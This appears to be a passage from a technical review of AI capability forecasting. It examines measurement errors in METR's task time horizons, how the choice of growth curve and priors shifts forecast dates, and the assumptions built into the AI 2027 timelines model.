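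To see why the typical and marginal horizons differ, suppose an AI's odds of passing an average one-hour task are 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose also that half of one-hour tasks are easier, with odds 20 times better, and half are harder, with odds 20 times worse. The AI passes 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, which averages 58%. The average falls below 80% because easy tasks can raise an 80% success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while hard ones can lower it by up to 80. If the average task has even odds, the two effects cancel exactly, so the two horizons agree at 50%.

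For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI from early 2025, Moss's typical 80% horizon is 21 minutes and the marginal one is 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure is about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly an order of magnitude, but that the correction would change timelines by no more than about a year. Moss's own forecast dates show a wider range:

| Horizon at 80% success | Growth curve | Date, typical | Date, marginal | Delay |
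|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Exponential | February 2029 | October 2030 | 20 months |
| One month | Quadratic | February 2028 | January 2029 | 11 months |
| One month | Power law | April 2028 | June 2029 | 14 months |
| 125 years | Exponential | December 2032 | August 2034 | 20 months |
| 125 years | Quadratic | February 2030 | December 2030 | 10 months |
| 125 years | Power law | September 2030 | September 2031 | 12 months |

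"About a year" is a fair estimate of the delay for the two accelerating curves, on which later doublings take less time, but it is too low for exponential growth. The delay there is 20 months, which is 4.7 doublings, or a factor of about 25. This matches the ratio between Moss's two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A factor of ten would mean a delay of 14 months. The delay under exponential growth is the same for both thresholds, as the formula for a constant error predicts. The error is constant because Moss's model assumes difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length.

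Kwa replied that METR's curve already includes the hard tasks, because it pools every attempt at tasks of a given length. METR's figure should therefore be closer to the marginal horizon than to the typical one. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one either. Barry, who had built a similar model, also calculated marginal horizons, but his 80% figures for recent leading AIs were about twice METR's, rather than a tenth of METR's.

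Barry thought the disagreement probably came from the tasks whose length is only an expert's estimate. If an AI fails a task listed as one hour long, the task may be unusually hard for its length, or it may really take a person four hours. Only the first explanation shortens the marginal horizon, but the two are hard to separate with one recorded time per task. Moss's model attributes all of the scatter to difficulty, while Barry's handles the estimated times separately. Moss conceded that any attempt to separate the two with the public data would depend heavily on priors, and that the same was largely true of 80% horizons in general.

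### Errors that change the trend

An error that grows with capability shifts a forecast more than one that inflates every horizon by the same factor. Suppose a forecaster draws a straight line through two points: GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6, with 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or 4.7 months each, and the line reaches 125 work-years after another 67 months. If both horizons are twice as long as they should be, the date moves 4.7 months later. But if GPT-4's is correct and only Opus 4.6's is twice too long, the true doubling time is 5.4 months and the date moves 16 months later. A line through all the AIs would be less sensitive to the last one, but the error would still change its slope.

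The mistake METR corrected was of this type. The old fit penalized steep curves, which tended to lower the horizons of weak AIs and raise those of strong ones, so progress looked faster than it was.

The choice of tasks has had a larger effect. When METR (2026) moved to its current task suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. This makes the date in a forecast that requires 14 more doublings nine months earlier, although the AIs had not changed. The doubling time since 2019 did not change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest AIs.

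Kwa argues that most such errors have little effect on the long-run trend because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. That is 13 doublings, so an overstatement of task length that grew to a factor of two over that range would change the doubling time by less than a tenth. Kwa also reports that Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, is concerned that recent trends are more vulnerable. Most of the longest tasks have no human times (Barry put it at about 25 of the longest 30), so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. If overestimated task lengths doubled the measured increase, the true increase was threefold and the doubling time was 5.7 months.

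The bias could also go the other way. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizons of the strongest AIs are too low. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to every other variation but could not test this one, because METR has not published the necessary data.

### Do hours measure difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. To check this assumption, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all AIs, that converts human time into difficulty. Their more elaborate model also gives each task its own difficulty, allows for similarities between tasks in the same family, and accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same outcome.

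They compared both models with the single-β version of METR's method. They divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups, and scored its predictions on the fifth, using four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models did better than the single-β version on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three methods give almost the same success curves, so the new models do little to correct the starting point of a forecast.

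Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability can move an AI's horizon from one to the other, almost four doublings. They also calculated each AI's ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these ability estimates followed METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in hours are wrong.

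A timeline also depends on converting ability to hours correctly, because forecasters state the required level in months or years of human work. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the roughly straight relationship to continue past the suite's longest tasks. If another flat stretch as wide as the one from 2 to 30 minutes lies beyond 30 hours, AIs could cross it almost at once, and the date would arrive up to 17 months sooner. A steep stretch would delay it. The current suite has no tasks that could show which is more likely, so the conversion is unidentified in the range that matters most to the forecast.

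### Longer tasks and work that is hard to check

In May 2026, METR added the last AI to its older chart, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent AIs such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. In the 14-doubling illustration, starting from 40 hours instead of 16 would bring the date forward by six months, and using the faster doubling time alone would bring it forward by ten.

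The AIs did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The AIs were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AIs intensively on tasks that a program can mark, so horizons measured on such tasks may grow faster than horizons for research as a whole.

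Naam argues this is already happening. From June to October 2026, the 80% horizon that OpenAI reported for its own internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart. If the gap keeps widening, the benchmark trend overstates the pace of progress in real work as well as its level. But Naam's comparison relies on horizons reconstructed from other benchmarks, and four months covers about one doubling, which is too short to establish a separate trend.

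## METR's time horizons: the choice of growth curve

Even if METR had measured every horizon exactly, a forecaster would still have to choose a curve to extrapolate them. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four growth curves to the same METR results. Three reached a horizon of 125 years at dates up to two and a half years apart, and the fourth almost never reached it.

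### Four curves through the same results

Moss borrowed a model from educational testing, where examiners compare students of different ability using questions of different difficulty. In this model, AI *i* passes task *j* with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the AI's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. An AI has even odds of completing the task when θ equals *b*.

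Ability has no natural unit, so Moss tied difficulty to human time. In the model, average task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need, and each task's difficulty also has a random component. This component is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

The AI's ability follows a curve over release dates, again with a random component, because two AIs released on the same day can differ. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. Moss tried this line and three curves that bend, using results for AIs up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. For each curve, the table gives the mean date and 95% interval for reaching each of two horizons at 50% success.

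| Curve for ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

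For the 125-year horizon, the quadratic curve's mean date falls 18 months before the linear curve's 95% interval begins, and the linear curve's mean falls after the quadratic interval ends. Each interval is valid only if its curve is right, so someone who read only the first row would think the date was known to within about 14 months either way.

The curves disagree less about nearer dates. Their means for a one-month horizon span 10 months, against 31 months for 125 years.

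Moss compared the fits using leave-one-out scores. Each result is predicted from all the others, and the score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the actual results. The four curves' scores were within about six points of one another, and the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was nearly identical, at about 0.067. Each score has sampling error, so a six-point difference is not the strong evidence it would be if the scores were exact, and Moss treats the curves as fitting equally well.

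This test also has little power to separate growth curves. When it hides one of an AI's results, the AI's other results still determine its ability fairly well, whichever curve is assumed. Hiding every result from the newest few AIs would be a harder test and much closer to forecasting, because a forecaster has no results from future AIs.

The power law can bend upward or downward, so fitting it gives some information about whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. The fitted curve accelerated, and the data did not support a downward bend under this model. But the saturating curve fitted about as well, so the evidence against a slowdown depends on assuming a power law.

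### A singularity whose date the data could not move

Moss's fifth curve, in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date, is the one whose date hardly moved from its prior. To see why, suppose the horizon grows as a power of 1/(time remaining), with the power chosen to give a doubling time of 4.3 months in September 2024, the middle of Moss's data. If one version becomes infinite in September 2034 and another in September 2044, the horizons they predict for the end of 2025 differ by less than 10%. That is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single AI's horizon, so METR's results cannot distinguish the two versions.

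A good fit to a long history doesn't solve the problem. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* cites von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who in 1960 fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve became infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with the population still finite.

### Why averaging over curves leaves the prior in place

A forecaster who cannot choose a curve might average over all of them, using Bayes's theorem to weight each one. If the curves all predicted the data about equally well, the data will barely change the weights.

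Averaging the mean dates of the three curves that reach 125 years gives December 2030 if they are weighted equally. Putting 80% on the linear curve and 10% on each of the other two gives January 2032, while putting 20% on the linear curve and 40% on each of the others gives September 2030. The average depends on the weights the forecaster chooses, and it doesn't show how much the curves disagree.

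If the saturating curve gets a quarter of the weight, there is roughly a one in four chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years, so the mean date is undefined. The median date still exists, but it depends on how much weight the saturating curve gets. This illustrates Moss's general point that priors dominate here.

Averaging over the curves is still better than choosing one and ignoring the rest, because the resulting range reflects how much they disagree. But averaging adds no information about which curve is right.

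### When a noncommittal prior favours the straight line

The forecaster could instead try to set the weights from the data, by comparing a straight line with a curve that may bend, but the result depends on the prior for the amount of bending.

Let *c* be the curvature, which is zero for a straight line. Suppose the data give an estimate of *c* with standard error *s*, and that the estimate is *z* standard errors from zero. The prior for *c* in the bending model is a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation *k* × *s*. If growth is truly a straight line, the estimate should vary around zero with variance *s*². If it may bend, the estimate should vary with the larger variance *s*²(1 + *k*²), because the true curvature varies too. Dividing the second bell curve by the first, at the estimate actually observed, gives the Bayes factor in favour of bending:

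$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}\,\exp\left[\frac{z^2k^2}{2(1+k^2)}\right]$$

The exponential increases support for the bending model because that model fits the data more closely. The factor in front reduces that support because the model spread its probability over many curvatures that the data rule out.

| Prior width *k* | *z* = 1 | *z* = 2 | *z* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 8.6 |
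| 100 | 0.016 | 0.074 | 0.90 |

An estimate one standard error from zero is very weak evidence about whether growth bends. With a narrow prior, the Bayes factor is close to 1. With a very wide prior (*k* = 100), the same estimate favours the straight line by about 60 to 1, and even an estimate three standard errors from zero slightly favours it. As *k* grows without limit, the Bayes factor goes to zero, so a completely flat prior would favour the straight line whatever the data showed.

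The wide prior implies implausibly large changes in growth, though a forecaster might choose it to assume as little as possible. If the standard error is 0.1 doublings per year squared and *k* is 100, a typical draw from the prior has a curvature of 10, which changes the pace of growth by 20 doublings a year within a single year. Hardly anyone believes that, and the straight line wins mainly because the curved model's predictions are absurd under this prior.

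The effect on dates can be large. This example gives Moss's linear and quadratic curves even prior odds, keeps each curve's mean date fixed and sets *z* to 1. With the same data, the averaged date for a 125-year time horizon is April 2031 when *k* is 1, March 2032 when *k* is 10 and July 2032 when *k* is 100.

The width of the prior can decide whether the bending model is favored, but it matters much less for estimating the curvature once that model has been chosen. The posterior mean for the curvature is then the estimate from the data multiplied by *k*²/(1 + *k*²), which is 0.99 at *k* = 10 and 0.9999 at *k* = 100.

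AI coding tools chose Moss's priors, and Moss thought they looked reasonable. Moss did not check how sensitive the results were to the priors, expecting little effect because there was so much data. That is probably right for the abilities of individual AIs, since each attempted many tasks. The argument is weaker for the shape of growth, because the number of AIs limits what the data can show about it, however many tasks each one attempts.

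### A plateau with a date

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, makes a more definite claim than Moss does with a saturating curve. It fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 leading AIs, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Such a curve is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, months before the paper was published.

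The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the sigmoid has an extra parameter, and the two methods minimise different errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every AI. The sigmoid was fitted to the horizon itself, so a 20% error for an AI with a two-hour horizon counts far more than a tenfold error for one with a horizon of a few seconds. The last few AIs therefore largely determine the sigmoid's shape. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is not fair.

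It also gives a reason to expect a plateau. In a second model, an AI's horizon is the base model's ability multiplied by a boost from training it to reason step by step. Each factor follows its own sigmoid. Growth can look exponential while one factor levels off and another rises quickly, but it ends if no new factor is added. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

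A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, so the simple sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value there. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, from July. If the inflection point was in June and the curve was between those two values, its ceiling was between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

The plateau dated to 2025 did not happen. METR had already measured a horizon above the ceiling before the paper appeared. In December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at 4 hours 49 minutes, using the same version of the task suite. Even the lower end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is more than ten times as long as the ceiling.

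The two-part model allows more growth. Its projections stay close to METR's seven-month doubling until July 2026 and then flatten. Continuing that doubling from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 gives about 7 hours in July 2026. After that, the reasoning part could at most double the horizon, and the base part, already past its midpoint, could add less than another doubling, so the ceiling was below about 28 hours. A 40-hour horizon exceeds that too, although the comparison is less exact because METR measured it with new tasks.

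Neither result rules out a later plateau. A defender of the two-part model could also say that some new technology added a third part in 2026. The paper allows for such breakthroughs, but unless forecasters say in advance what would count as one, they can reconcile the model with any amount of growth.

Moss's saturating curve can also be tested soon, because it almost never reaches a one-month horizon. If a month means 167 working hours, that horizon is only two doublings beyond a working week, which would take about seven months at the recent pace.

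### How long acceleration can go unnoticed

Better measurements should eventually separate exponential from faster growth, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that they cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth curve. This is because ability can grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. If ability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*², it becomes infinite on a finite date, whereas a rate proportional to *A* ln *A* makes it accelerate forever but stay finite. The two curves can look the same over a short enough period.

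Another weakness of time horizons for this purpose is that, as Ord points out, they can become infinite while other measures of intelligence remain finite. An AI whose success rate levelled off at 60% on very long tasks would have no finite 50% horizon, even though it would still fail 40% of those tasks.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how many improvements an observer must see to detect acceleration in an idealised case. Improvements arrive at random, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The average wait between them stays constant if growth is steady, but if growth is accelerating, each improvement raises the arrival rate by a fixed proportion, so the waits tend to shrink. The observer sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate and how strong any acceleration would be. The observer decides once between steady growth and acceleration, after a number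 of improvements fixed in advance.

The table shows how many improvements the observer needs in order to keep both kinds of error at or below 5%. It assumes that each doubling of capability takes about 76% as long as the one before. All times are averages under acceleration.

| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Improvements needed | Total growth by then | Months until the decision | Months left before the explosion |
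|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Let ℓ be the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement. By the *k*th improvement, the two hypotheses differ by *k*ℓ in log arrival rate, and the evidence from a single wait is proportional to the square of that difference. The total evidence from *n* improvements is therefore proportional to ℓ²*n*³. The observer can decide between the hypotheses once this total reaches a fixed level, so the number of improvements needed is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). At 5% error and with small ℓ, it is about 3.2ℓ^(−2/3). If acceleration is an eighth as strong, the observer needs four times as many improvements.

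METR's chart gives an observer much less data. Going from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes to a working week takes about nine doublings, which matches the requirement in the table for doubling-sized improvements. But if each doubling took 90% as long as the one before, the observer would need about 15. Both figures assume perfect measurement and a known initial rate. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that an observer who did not know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough.

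The calculation could be too pessimistic about how soon acceleration can be detected. If real progress consists of many small improvements, it is more regular than the model, in which each improvement is the size of a doubling, and acceleration would show up after fewer doublings. The detection limit therefore depends on another nuisance parameter, the size of an improvement, which nobody knows because an improvement in this model has no direct counterpart in the data.

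### An explosion that is certain but takes infinitely long on average

The same paper shows how weak acceleration affects the expected date. Let ε measure the strength of the feedback from AI progress to further progress. Growth is exponential at ε = 0, and capability becomes infinite in finite time if ε is above 0. In the version without randomness, with *g* as the present growth rate, the wait is

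$$T = \frac{1}{\varepsilon g}$$

Halving ε doubles the wait. The wait exceeds *t* only if ε is smaller than 1/(*gt*), so a very long wait requires ε to be just above zero. If the prior has some density there, the probability that ε is below 1/(*gt*) is roughly that density times 1/(*gt*). The chance of waiting longer than *t* therefore falls as 1/*t*.

With the paper's illustrative prior, and assuming that ε is above zero, the chance that the wait exceeds *t* is about 8.7 months divided by *t*. That is under 4% for twenty years and about 0.7% for a century. The mean wait is the total area under the curve of this chance plotted against *t*. The area between 5 and 10 years is about 6 months, and each further doubling of *t* adds about another 6 months, without end. The mean wait is therefore infinite, although the explosion is certain to happen and the median wait is under a year and a half.

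The infinite mean comes entirely from values of ε close to zero, where acceleration is hardest to detect. If the forecaster excluded values below 0.05, the longest possible wait in this version would be about 11 years, and the mean would be finite. That cut would be hard to justify with data, because a record generated with ε = 0.01 looks almost exactly like steady exponential growth. Forecasters who use such models should report medians and the chance of arrival by particular dates, since a mean can depend on a part of the prior that nobody thought about.

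The paper also proves that its model no longer produces a singularity if there is a fixed delay, however short, before each improvement starts helping researchers. With a three-month delay, growth still accelerates enormously, and the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The delay might therefore have little effect on a forecast of when AI reaches a required finite level, but there would be no date of infinite capability to forecast.

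### The case for an exponential, and the results of 2026

Forecasters who prefer a plain exponential can cite older data. In METR's original comparison, which covered AIs from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than linear growth in hours or a curve with a singularity. Kwa objected that the first version of Moss's reanalysis left out early AIs. He expected the exponential and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the full record best.

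Moss then refitted all four curves with the older AIs included, and the leave-one-out scores moved to within about three points of each other. Progress was slower before Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, so the longer record has a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The longer record is therefore good evidence against some sharply bending curves, but it also counts against a constant rate of growth.

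A simpler curve has the advantage that it cannot bend to fit noise, and the Bayes factor above quantifies that advantage. But the exponential has an additional, uncounted parameter if the forecaster also chooses the year in which the data begin. METR's doubling time more than halves as that year moves from 2019 to 2024.

Results from 2026 test how well these trends forecast. The table starts from Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 and projects it ten to twelve months ahead, using METR's doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024. We compare these projections with the horizon Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, a working week or about 40 hours.

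| Forecast | Predicted horizon, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | Under 4 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 196 days | 16–19 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | 27–37 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | 57–91 hours |

The slow exponential predicted the result poorly, though better than the sigmoid did. The result lies between the predictions of the two faster curves. The comparison is approximate because METR used new tasks, and it rests on one data point, the leading AI. Even so, an error of a factor of two would not be enough to make the sigmoid's prediction fit.

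In January 2026 Cotra made a forecast of this kind, noting that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be less than about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, and the November result is around its 80th percentile.

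A related forecast missed by more. It used data up to April 2026 to predict time horizons for AIs that must answer without writing out their reasoning. The median forecast was that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, because GPT-6 Astra passes nearly all of the tasks in the test.

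These misses are all on the slow side, but they are not enough to tell which curve is right. Moss's linear curve has a constant doubling time of 4.3 months. The quadratic curve's mean dates imply an average doubling time of 2.4 months between late 2027 and late 2029. If the quadratic curve matched the linear curve's pace in September 2024 and sped up steadily afterwards, its doubling time in November 2026 should be about 3 months. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, roughly midway between the linear curve's 4.3 and the quadratic curve's 3.

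An index of benchmark scores gives stronger evidence of a speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its headline estimate, based on the index, is a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, as reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3, relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

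If that is a 95% interval, the estimate is about three standard errors from no change on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster can choose a sensible prior width here, because it is reasonable to expect the pace to change by a factor of two either way, but not by a factor of a billion. A prior standard deviation of about a factor of two corresponds to *k* = 3 and gives a Bayes factor of 18 to 1 in favour of a change. The Bayes factor would be lower if METR chose October 2025 as the dividing date after seeing the scores. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the explanation that AI itself caused much of the speed-up.

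Progress can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, AIs would need 12.6 doublings to reach a horizon of 125 work-years. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach it in about August 2030. If the pace also rose 1.9-fold at the end of each year, they would reach it in about February 2029. The index shows one rise in pace since October 2025, which is consistent with both scenarios.

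## The AI 2027 timelines model: how one shape assumption fixed the date

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story, published in April 2025, in which an AI company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Lifland and Jurkovic's accompanying timelines forecast extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. METR's chart included only eleven AIs at the time, too few to determine how growth would continue, so the forecasters assigned their own probabilities to three growth curves.

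In the AI 2027 timelines model, a superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. With 5% of its computing power, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers. The authors' most likely year for this was 2027, but that was not their median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for confusing the two.

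### Two methods and three sets of forecasters

The first method extends METR's 80% horizon, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months, until it reaches the required level. Lifland put that level at ten years and Jurkovic at a month and a half, though the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* says "nobody really knows" what it is. The table gives the two forecasters' other main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets.

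| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | Exactly 15 minutes | METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Chance of exponential growth | Lifland 45%, Jurkovic 50% | Judged |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Lifland 45%, Jurkovic 40% | Judged |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | Judged |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5–30) | Judged from price trends |
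| Lead of companies' internal AIs over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25–6) | Judged |
| Speed-up of software research from a superhuman coder | Lifland 8.5 times (2.5–40), Jurkovic 5.5 times (2–20) | Judged |

The simulation first calculates how many months of progress remain at the 2024 pace. It then shortens that time because better AIs help researchers improve the next ones. This help speeds up only the software half of progress, not the growth of computing power.

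The second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The forecasters estimated when AIs would match the best humans on it, and then how long they would need to close the gaps between these tidy tasks and real work. The gaps include the time horizon, handling large codebases, and working without automatic feedback.

Lifland's middle estimates add up to 18 months for the horizon gap and 24.5 months for the other gaps. Jurkovic's add up to 16 and 16.6 months. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch used the same model, and their estimates add up to 12.7 and 61.9 months. They expected the horizon gap to close soonest but reached the latest date because they gave much longer estimates for the other gaps, for which there was hardly any data.

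| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | August 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | October 2027 | January 2032 |
| After adjusting for factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### Why a finite time can hold endless doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before. The time for *N* doublings is

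$$T = D + Dd + Dd^2 + \dots + Dd^{N-1}$$

Multiplying both sides by *d* moves every term one place along. Subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except the first term and the new last one, so *T* − *dT* = *D* − *Dd*^*N*, and

$$T = D\,\frac{1-d^{N}}{1-d}$$

At *d* = 1 the formula doesn't apply, and the total is *DN*. If *d* is below 1, *d*^*N* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, so the total stays below *D*/(1 − *d*). The table uses a first doubling of 4 months.

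| Doubling factor *d* | Months for 14 doublings | Months for 28 doublings | Upper bound for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.92 | 34 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 41 | 61 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 53 | 98 | 400 |
| 1 | 56 | 112 | None |
| 1.05 | 78 | 234 | None |

Fourteen doublings multiply the horizon by about 16,000, and 28 multiply it by about 270 million. With exponential growth, 28 doublings take 56 months longer than 14. The difference falls to 11 months at *d* = 0.92 and to less than three at *d* = 0.85. A forecaster who assumes *d* = 0.85 can therefore produce a narrow range of dates while knowing almost nothing about the required horizon.

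The uncertainty moves to *d*. The bound doubles each time the distance between *d* and 1 halves. It is 40 months at *d* = 0.9, 80 at 0.95 and 4,000 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as *d* approaches 1. But a very distant bound has little influence on a forecast. At *d* = 0.99, 14 doublings take nearly as long as under exponential growth, and the required level matters about as much. The required level stops affecting the forecast much only when the number of doublings needed is well above 1/(1 − *d*), which is 10 at *d* = 0.9 and 100 at *d* = 0.99.

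### What the assumption did to the forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic set *d* at 0.9 for accelerating growth. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take at most 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, it takes about 10 doublings to reach Jurkovic's required level and about 16 to reach Lifland's. The next table shows how many months each would take without any help from AI.

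| Growth | Jurkovic's level | Lifland's level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 8 |
| Exponential | 45 | 73 | 28 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 72 | 168 | 96 |

The two forecasters' required levels differ by a factor of about 80. That difference shifts the forecast date by more than two years if growth is exponential, but by eight months if growth accelerates. Most of Lifland's own uncertainty lies between required levels of one month and 1,200 years. That range corresponds to waits of 42 to 104 months under exponential growth, and of 28 to 41 months when each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

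Running the remaining steps, including the AI speed-up, with Lifland's middle values gives a superhuman coder in about December 2026 if growth accelerates and July 2028 if it is exponential. The published median, August 2027, falls between these dates. The most likely year in Lifland's simulation was 2026, which fits the accelerating case. That case has since failed, at least with these middle values, because it requires a ten-year horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon in November was about a working week at 50% success.

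Besides acceleration, the model made another strong assumption, that AI help would bring a speed-up of 8.5 times. This number couldn't be measured in 2025 either. In the same reconstruction, AI help cuts the remaining wait roughly in half, even when the underlying growth is exponential.

### titotal's tests

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal, examined both the write-up and the code. One test, which titotal credits to a Reddit user, changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

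Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 extra doublings. At 4.5 months each, they add more than 13 years. If each is 10% shorter than the last, they add only eight months to the 37 already needed at Lifland's level. The runs with accelerating growth therefore kept their early peak, while the exponential runs gave much later dates, which made the median later too.

The simulation also left out the uncertainty in two inputs. It fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, despite METR's wide error bars, and fixed *d* at 0.9 whenever growth accelerated. The second omission matters more. With Lifland's required level, lowering *d* from 0.9 to 0.85 shortens the wait from 37 months to 28, and raising it to 0.95 lengthens the wait to 51.

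To check the fit to past data, titotal ran the model's median curves backwards. With the AI speed-up included, the accelerating curve missed METR's earlier horizons badly, and the exponential curve fitted them only loosely. The model also got the speed-up wrong for 2022, putting it at about 0.6, where 1 means no help from AI. That value implies that the weaker AI tools of the time made researchers slower than having none.

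titotal then fitted two three-parameter curves directly to METR's data. One had the same form as the model's accelerating curve, with *d* at about 0.92, and became infinite before 2030. The other, which accelerated more gently, gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. The two fits were almost equally good, and both were better than the curves in the forecast. So the data can supply a value for *d*, but only after the forecaster has assumed that every doubling shrinks by the same proportion.

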